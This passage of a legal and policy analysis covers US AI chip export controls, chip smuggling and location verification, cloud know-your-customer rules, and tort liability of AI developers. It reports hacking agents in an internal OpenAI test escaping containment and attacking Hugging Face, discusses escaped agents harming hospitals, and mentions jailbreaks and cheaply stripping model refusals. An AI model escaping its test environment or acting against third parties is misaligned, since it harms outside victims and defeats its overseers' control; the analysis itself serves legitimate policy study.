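Morrison Foerster describes two provisions against evasion. Under the first, BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and work as a unit, to stop a developer from reaching 30,000 chips by renting from 40 sites just under the limit. It is less clear whether this applies when the sites belong to unrelated companies and the customer connects them itself. The second covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian operator that bought its chips for local banks would need a licence before giving a large share of them to a Chinese laboratory.

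Data centres and exporters must check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Operators already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, but Bureau of Industry and Security officials exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce thinks diversion is likely. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

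That exemption makes ownership checks more important. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its best chips to companies that looked American-owned but were Chinese-controlled. If that is right, an exporter that checks only the parent company's name will approve some of the buyers the rule is meant to catch.

### How chips get past the checks

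The best-documented smuggling case shows the same weakness. The Financial Times traced a trading network around Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) reports the findings in Korean. BIS added the Chinese server maker Inspur to its list of restricted companies in March 2023, but the listing did not cover Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, which kept buying Nvidia chips. In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres. The newspaper's sources said many of the chips reached China. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would pay for about 90,000 chips, three times as many as the frontier run needs.

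Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and for proof that most of their owners and executives are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed had grown out of a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese games company, which may have helped it show a respectable history. In late 2024 BIS found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, and took this as a sign that they might be on their way to China. Most of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports came after that. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

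Other evidence of chip smuggling varies in strength. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. No court has yet tested the allegation. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and carried into China. Nvidia called this far-fetched. But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling the company's chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Huang had strong commercial reasons not to admit this, so it is hard to doubt that smuggling happens, though its scale remains uncertain.

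BIS tried to deal with affiliates like Aivres in September 2025, when it expanded its restrictions to cover companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce with China, and extended the suspension in 2026. Congress may rely more on insiders. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) reported that the Senate had unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. An employee who sees servers being secretly shipped out may be a better source than the buyer's documents.

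Smuggling may also matter less than it did, because the US government now approves so many sales. Kenyon reports that it approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If they all arrived and performed like H100s, they could carry out 30 of the frontier runs at once. But Beijing has reportedly been reluctant to let companies buy them.

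### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would add a technical check to the paperwork. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, and would require licence holders to notify BIS about problems such as diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), carried by Senator Banks's office in July, reported that the Senate might attach the proposal to its annual defence bill, whose contents were not yet settled.

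One way to locate a chip is for a trusted server to send it a message that only that chip can answer, and measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. With a server in Singapore, that is accurate enough to distinguish Johor in Malaysia from Shenzhen in China. A smuggler could make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer. BIS would still have to decide what to do about a chip that stopped answering, since a broken chip and a stolen one would look the same.

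The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without it BIS must choose between restricting exports broadly and accepting large-scale diversion. The argument is persuasive for smuggling, because with location verification BIS would have learned much sooner if Megaspeed's chips had left Malaysia. But location verification would not show who was using a chip that had stayed there, and renting is a legal and often easier way to get the same computing power.

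### The unfinished cloud rule

The first attempt at a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies was aimed at foreign hackers, not AI training. The hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and abandoning them before investigators arrived. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

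In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined the two duties and contained all five steps. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Companies would also have had to report any training run that met the definition within 15 days. Resellers abroad would have had to make the same checks, and Commerce could have barred particular foreign customers or restricted accounts from particular countries.

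Biden's order provisionally covered models whose training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Thirty thousand H100s peak at about 3 × 10¹⁹ at 16-bit precision, so the 96-day run would have met the first condition but not the second. A foreign developer could have avoided a report by using fewer chips for longer. Commerce had the power to replace this definition.

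Commerce never finished the rule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction behind the training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could still finish the part of the rule on identity checks, but would probably want a new presidential order before reviving the reports.

A narrower duty for cloud companies has also ended, because it depended on the control on model weights that BIS rescinded in November. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* includes a warning sign for companies that rent computing power to foreign customers training advanced models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that such a company could be aiding an illegal export if the customer later sent the weights abroad, so the company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

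### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule covers only overseas data centres, because chips that stay in the United States are not exported. The EAR do not stop a Chinese laboratory that needs a licensed operator in Johor from renting 30,000 chips in Virginia, unless the cloud company knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the bill would require foreign entities to get a BIS licence to reach controlled items through a cloud network or similar system. According to BillTrack50, the bill's definition of remote access covers a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from outside the item's physical location, if that access poses a serious national-security risk. Since a model can be an item too, the bill might also help settle whether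 using a hosted model is an export.

The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later action. The bill would only allow Commerce to write rules, and Commerce would have to choose the threshold and the checks. The rules would need to take parent companies into account, as the November rule does, because export law usually treats a company incorporated in Delaware as American even if its owners are in Beijing.

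A cloud company would also have to check all its large customers to find the foreign ones. Reporting the American ones too would then add little cost, but the bill would not authorize Commerce to require it.

### Customer privacy and American customers

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars cloud companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving the government records about a customer, with some exceptions. These include the customer's consent, a subpoena or court order, and an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An unusually large order for chips would rarely count as an emergency. The government can get a customer's name, payment details and length of service with a subpoena, but it generally needs a court order for more detailed records.

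This probably explains the modest aim of the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would amend existing law to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors evidently thought companies needed protection even for voluntary reports. Until such a bill passes, a company could include consent to these reports in its contracts. A reporting requirement would be safest in a statute that expressly overrides the 1986 Act, because a regulation under IEEPA might conflict with that Act.

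The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, is a smaller obstacle. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records from the phone company. But it left in place older decisions that give little protection to records people share with a bank. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals much less about a person's life than a map of their movements, and the relevant customers are mostly companies. A rule that made providers inspect customers' code or training data would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

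Officials' access to the records also needs safeguards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no opportunity for a neutral review of the demand before complying. A KYC statute should give cloud companies the opportunity for such a review.

The larger legal problem is that both available statutes concern foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports and foreign persons, and IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Neither lets Commerce require a report about an American company that rents American chips to train a model for American users. Congress could pass a statute covering domestic customers, since renting out computing power is plainly interstate commerce.

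In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, regardless of nationality, that bought enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's plans and be able to shut down its work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 dropped these requirements, and under California and New York law, a large training run triggers duties only for the developer.

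### Developers with their own data centres

All of these cloud proposals assume that the developer and the owner of the chips are different companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, so under a cloud rule it would be reporting on itself. A check on chip sales would identify a developer that buys from Nvidia, but it would show only that the developer owns a lot of chips. The developer can use those chips for years to train many models, and the sale provides no information about which of them are dangerous.

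A model that its developer uses only internally is therefore the hardest of the four cases for KYC rules. If the developer rents its computing, the cloud company can see that a large run has begun months before any public announcement, but if the developer owns the chips, nobody outside can see the run. Congress could require owners to report their own large runs, and the Defense Production Act may already allow something similar, but that would be a disclosure rule that depends on developers' honesty, as SB 53 does.

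Even perfect information about computing use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July. Officials would have learned that OpenAI was using many chips, which was already well known. The danger came from the models' behavior during a test, which chip-hours do not measure.

For a hosted model, a report would mainly give the government time. Commerce acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, in a letter that gave no reasons. Notice at the start of a 96-day training run would have let officials arrange tests and consider a public rule before anyone depended on the model. But Anthropic is an American company, so no KYC law or pending federal bill would require that notice. Amazon, one of Anthropic's computing suppliers, did alert officials in June, but it had learned of the jailbreak by testing the model, not from Anthropic's use of its servers.

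Early notice would be more valuable if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since BIS can do little after the upload. A report on a training run would not include the developer's release plans, so BIS would have to ask for them. After publication, KYC checks could still identify someone renting thousands of chips to serve the model or train a successor. They would miss a criminal who spent $14,000 removing the model's refusals, or who used their own server.

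The checks can delay a foreign developer's next open-weight model. Moonshot now needs its overseas suppliers to obtain licences if it wants thousands of Nvidia chips, and the delay could be substantial. The same rules give Chinese companies a reason to train on Chinese chips. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by China Money Network, says that Nvidia's chips still make top-level work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path". Americans can still download the models Moonshot has already published and run them on an American cloud without anyone having to report it.

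## When can people harmed by an AI model recover damages from its developer?

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator to act, usually under tort law. State judges have mostly developed these rules on compensation for wrongful injury case by case. Tort law has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it can apply to the small developers and cheap fine-tunes that the state safety acts and customer checks miss. But victims have to prove a lot about how the harm happened, which is difficult when a criminal used the model.

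### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it; the breach caused the harm; the harm was a foreseeable kind of result; the law compensates that kind of loss |
| Product liability | A commercial seller supplied a product that was defective when it left the seller; the defect injured someone or damaged other property |
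| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care; it is not in common use; the harm came from that risk |

A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one cracked brake pad in a batch. It seldom matters for software because every copy is the same. A design defect affects every copy. In California, a plaintiff can prove one by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Many other states require evidence of a reasonable, safer alternative design. The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning.

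The standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity is blasting with dynamite. A blasting company has to pay for damage from flying rock even if it took every precaution. Some scholars, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, would apply the same rule to training and deploying frontier models. But courts rarely add to the category, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is in common use, which counts against including it.

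### Suing over an attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal opens an account with an American developer, jailbreaks its hosted model and has the model break into a hospital's network. The attack scrambles the hospital's records, an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital, and a patient dies. The hospital spends $20 million on repairs and loses $50 million in revenue. The patient's family and the hospital sue the developer for negligence.

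People harmed by an AI model first have to show that its developer owed them a duty of care. People generally owe this duty when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. They usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. If a criminal used a model to break into a computer system, the developer would argue that it had only failed to stop a crime, while the plaintiffs would argue that it had built and run the system that broke in.

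A similar argument succeeded at an early stage in *Bouck v. Meta*, which Goldman (2026) covers in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The plaintiffs there had lost money to investment scams advertised on Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped write the ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that they did not need to show a special relationship because they alleged that Meta had done more than "just sit idle".

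Breach depends on what precautions were reasonable. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a better filter costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million attack from 3% to 1%, it prevents $2 million of expected loss a year, so the developer should have installed it.

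Juries rarely get such neat figures, but developers now publish some useful evidence. A hospital attacked through GPT-5.6 Sol could point out that OpenAI's later Astra model refused far more forbidden cyber requests in the company's own tests. The hospital would still have to show that OpenAI could have built those safeguards earlier. It would also help plaintiffs to show that the developer ignored its own published safety framework. In many states, breaking a safety statute is itself evidence of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. Plaintiffs could try to apply it to violations of SB 53, but courts might not agree.

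The plaintiffs must then prove that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer could argue that the criminal would have used another model, since the best open-weight models are only months behind in cyber capability. This argument is strong if the hospital's security was poor but weak if the attack needed the newest model. The plaintiffs have a better chance if the developer hosted the model, because the developer may have logs of what the model did and a court can order it to produce them.

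The criminal's decision to attack also makes it harder for victims to recover damages. Courts sometimes hold that a later crime breaks the chain of causation, but generally not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that same crime. Developers test their models for hacking ability and write policies against criminal use, so they would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

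Even so, judges may refuse on policy grounds to make a manufacturer pay for its customers' crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed shooting victims no duty to market their guns more carefully, partly because the connection between a manufacturer and a particular criminal was so remote. A model provider is more closely connected to its users because it deals with them directly and can close their accounts.

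If the plaintiffs win, the criminal's role may still reduce what they receive. A jury might assign 80% of the fault to the criminal, 15% to the developer and 5% to the hospital for its weak passwords. In some states the developer would owe the family only 15% of its losses, and the criminal's share would go unpaid if the police never made an arrest. In California the developer might have to pay all of the family's financial losses, but only 15% of the damages for losing a relative's companionship.

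The developer could in theory recover some of any damages it pays from the user, though few hackers could repay a hospital's losses. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that xAI has sued a man who allegedly bypassed the safeguards of its Grok model to produce sexual images of children.

Finally, the economic-loss rule generally prevents a negligence plaintiff from recovering financial losses that do not result from physical injury or property damage. After a gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for months, the California Supreme Court refused in 2019 to let nearby businesses recover the income they lost when residents moved away. The rule would not affect the patient's family, but it threatens most of the hospital's $70 million claim because courts disagree about whether scrambled data counts as damaged property. A pharmacy that lost customers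 while the hospital was closed would probably recover nothing.

This rule matters more in a bigger attack. A model that halted bank payments for a week might cost businesses billions of dollars without injuring anyone, and most of those businesses would have no negligence claim.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

Most of the AI injury cases so far concern what chatbots told their users. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, who started using the Character.AI app shortly after he turned 14. He became attached to one of the AI characters that users can talk to on the app, which was modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

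On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her ruling that the app counted as a product when Garcia's claims concerned faults in the app itself, but not when they concerned the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages. Futurism reported that Conway also let Garcia pursue the product claims against Google and the founders, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

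The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the company's attempt to appeal. She therefore declined to rule for the company at that stage, a narrower ruling than the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests. The question never reached an appeals court. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, according to the case tracker swspeech.pages.dev. *The Warning Label*, by scenarica, describes the settlement as part of a package covering cases in four states.

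Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other cases so that one judge could handle them all. MLex reported that the San Francisco judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

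The coordination order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), decided only how the cases would proceed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' request, which discussed eight of the cases. Of those eight, five involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four relied on negligence per se. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. More claims have followed, including three that the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October.

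### The main rulings of 2026

Some newer lawsuits involve users who harmed other people, so they are closer to the hospital example. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had worsened his delusions. Separate lawsuits concern the two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case about the suicide while a state court considered the killing, an order that concerned only timing.

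The same month, before further harm occurred, a San Francisco court ordered OpenAI to cut off a ChatGPT user's access for three weeks. A woman using the name Jane Doe had said that the user was a danger to her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which usually means giving a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that the user was not a party to the case and so could not defend his speech rights.

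A hospital could use Doe's theory if a developer had been warned about a hacker and left the hacker's account open. But the hospital would have to know about the hacker before the attack to get a similar court order, and the order would cover only one account.

A California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube may be the year's most important for AI developers. The jury found the companies negligent in a case brought by a user known as K.G.M., who said their social media platforms were addictive. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that her product liability claims never reached the jury because the trial court held that the platforms were not products. That reasoning conflicts with Conway's, although neither decision binds other courts. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that, after the verdict, the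 judge rejected the companies' speech defence and distinguished liability for a platform's design from liability for its content.

These cases show that a claim about the design of an AI system or a platform can get past the first stage of a lawsuit, and that a jury may accept a similar claim. They do not show that a developer must pay for a mass attack. In most of them, the victim was the user, the product is known, and the family has the chat logs. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would first have to trace the attack to a model. Its claim would also concern a different kind of defect, the model's ability to find flaws in a network rather than a chatbot's tendency to keep a lonely teenager talking.

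The lawsuits over two mass shootings would be better guides to when developers owe damages, if courts decide them. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a widow's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Edelson (2026), allege that OpenAI knew of the danger eight months in advance and did not tell the police.

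Both disputes depend on what the developer knew. This gives developers a reason not to monitor their users closely, because close monitoring produces the evidence that plaintiffs need to prove knowledge. But a jury could find a developer negligent for not monitoring.

### The speech defence

The rule that a damages award counts as government action comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 libel award to an Alabama official. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court held that a soldier's father could not recover damages for emotional distress from a church that had picketed near his son's funeral, because the church's signs, though cruel, addressed public issues.

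Courts have disagreed about dangerous instructions. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* applies the same reasoning to AI outputs.

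Winter helps developers less than it first appears to. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A model that writes and runs code for a customer is more like this software than like an encyclopedia.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) reached the opposite result. James Perry followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered three people for money, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and several nearby states, held that the First Amendment did not protect a publisher that deliberately helped murderers. It indicated that a publisher that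 merely foresaw that a reader might misuse a book would have much stronger protection.

A developer could easily distinguish itself from Paladin if it trained its model to refuse requests for attack plans, but less easily if it removed the model's refusals and advertised it to hackers. For cases between those extremes, AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if chatbot output is protected speech, most tort claims will fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement to violence. Speech counts as incitement only if it is intended and likely to produce lawless action almost immediately, and a chatbot's answer to a private question would seldom meet that test.

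In the hospital case, the speech defence would be weak if the model broke into the network itself. If the model only explained a technique that the criminal carried out, the developer could rely on *Winter*. The hospital would answer that its claim concerns the design of the safeguards. That answer is only partly convincing, because a filter that blocks hacking advice is a design feature, but it works by selecting content.

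### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives providers of online services a separate defence. Courts may not treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The defence does not cover information that they helped create or develop. A newspaper website is therefore not liable for a defamatory reader comment but can be liable for its own article.

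A chatbot's answer looks more like the article, because the developer's model wrote it. Fortune (2025) noted that Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg held that, on the facts alleged, Section 230 did not protect Meta because its AI had written some of the false text in the scam ads. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had promoted ads that the scammers wrote.

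The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. In June, Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped make the false statements, the case amounted to one about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars suits of that type under state law. Goldman reports that another judge in the same district followed this ruling in July.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) surveys the other decisions and finds the law unsettled. A court in the same district let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, has held that even TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos are TikTok's own speech and so fall outside Section 230. The general pattern is bad for developers, because a model that writes new text does much more than recommend a video.

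Section 230 also protects companies less at the start of a case than it used to. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises an August decision that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it this protection. A developer that loses on this point in California may therefore have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal, which makes a settlement more attractive.

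### Claims over published weights

If the criminal had instead downloaded an American model and run it on a rented server, the developer would have no account to suspend and no logs to give the plaintiffs. Investigators who found the attacking server might be unable to tell which model it ran, let alone who operated it. A claim based on what the developer knew about a dangerous user would fail, because the developer would have known nothing about its users.

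Recovering damages is also harder if someone modified the model after its release, because a product liability plaintiff must normally show that the defect existed when the product left the seller. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the machine had been reasonably safe when sold. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests similarly disables a safety feature that the developer built in.

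The same court allows an exception for a product deliberately designed to work without its safety feature. A hospital could argue that the exception covers open weights, because developers publish them so that people can modify them, and removing a model's refusals costs little. It could also sue for negligence, arguing that the developer was careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities behind safeguards it knew would not last. Negligence is probably the best claim against an open-weight developer, but a jury would have to weigh it against the benefits of openness to researchers, small companies and the people who defend networks.

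Open-weight licences usually provide the model "as is" and disclaim the developer's liability. Such a clause may defeat a claim by a business that downloaded the model and agreed to the licence, but it cannot bind a hospital or patient who never agreed to it. scenarica notes that OpenAI answered a complaint about medical advice by citing terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT alone. A warning like that does not help bystanders such as the hospital's patients, who were not using the model and had no chance to heed it.

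A claim against the platform that hosts the files is less likely to succeed. Hugging Face could argue that Section 230 protects it from claims that treat it as the publisher of another company's weights, because the weights are information provided by someone else. A business that modifies the weights and sells the result would have a much weaker argument, because it helped to create the dangerous version.

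### When the developer is the only user

A lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test, would avoid several of these obstacles. No criminal intervened between the developer and the harm. OpenAI chose the task, told the models to hack and ran the test environment that failed to contain them. The models sent commands to another company's computers, so a speech defence would be weak. OpenAI also could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the models caused the harm autonomously. A state law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from using that defence since January 2026.

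Product liability would fit poorly because OpenAI had not supplied the models to anyone. Negligence would fit well except for the type of loss. Hugging Face probably spent money on investigation and repairs, and the economic-loss rule may bar it from recovering these costs if the attack did not damage its property.

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows victims to sue for such costs, but only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in the summer that access through an AI agent counts under the statute as access by a person, not by the agent. Deciding which person is difficult. OpenAI's staff intended the models to hack something, but apparently not Hugging Face, so the company could argue that nobody had the required intent.

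Internal testing is also the strongest case for strict liability. Very few companies run hundreds of hacking agents without safeguards, so the activity is not in common use the way chatbots are. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and killed a patient, a court could reasonably compare the test to blasting. The plaintiffs would still have to show that even careful testing carries a highly significant risk of physical harm.

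Lawsuits are of little use if the victim never learns who attacked it. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI because OpenAI came forward. A small business that found an intruder in its network might never trace the intrusion to an experiment at an AI laboratory.

### Foreign developers and the Americans who use their models

An American court may have no power over a company in China that only puts model weights online. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his claim, because the company had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not specifically targeted that state. A developer whose files anyone in the world can download would make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the developer also ran a chatbot app for paying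 American customers.

A plaintiff who won a case against a Chinese developer would still have to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but they seem less likely to enforce a large award against one of the country's leading AI companies. If the company had no American assets, the plaintiff would probably collect nothing.

The realistic defendants for harm caused by a Chinese model are American companies that use it. A Texas firm that retrains a DeepSeek model and sells it can be sued like any other developer. In many states, product liability also extends to distributors and retailers. Some states protect sellers who did not make the product, but they often withdraw that protection, as Texas does, when a court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. If a court treated a hosted model as a product, an American cloud company selling access to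 a Chinese model might be liable for its design.

This gives cloud companies some reason to test foreign models before offering them, but it has no effect on criminals who download the weights and run them on their own computers.

### Bills to widen or narrow liability

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product. It would cover software that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective, which includes frontier models. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects.

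Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a federal bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue within four years. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it was enacted, which might be open to constitutional challenge.

Two other provisions would matter for large attacks. The bill would count financial injury as harm, which could help plaintiffs avoid the economic-loss rule. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue DeepSeek, though not to collect an award. The bill would leave the problem of the criminal's intervening act mostly to the courts.

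In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. Hawley's 2023 proposal to exclude generative AI from Section 230 also failed to become law. Of the bills selected for Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, had been enacted by mid-June.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further by making developers liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. It targeted model conduct that the user did not intend and that would be a tort if a human had done it, so it was better suited to harm caused by an escaped agent than to a criminal's use of a model in an attack. The legislature did not pass it that year. California's more modest AB 316 removes one defence but leaves plaintiffs to prove everything else.

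Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but it has not been enacted. It would shield developers that publish certain technical information from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their models. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion in property damage if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers that met these conditions would not be liable even if their ordinary carelessness caused the harm.

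### Could federal law displace these claims?

Congress can override state tort law, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to do so in part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports that the administration's framework calls for a single national AI standard and advises against letting states hold developers responsible for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". A statute with this wording could end the hospital's claim, because the hacker was a third party acting unlawfully. It would not clearly protect OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, because no third party misused the models in that case.

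The framework is a proposal and has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, which Congress had not done by early December. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state's tort law without authority from Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

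If Congress tries again, the statute's wording could decide whether injured people can still sue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover tort claims and let a widower sue over a propeller without a guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), another federal statute barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices. The Court held that this word included tort duties, so a patient injured when a heart catheter burst lost his claim.

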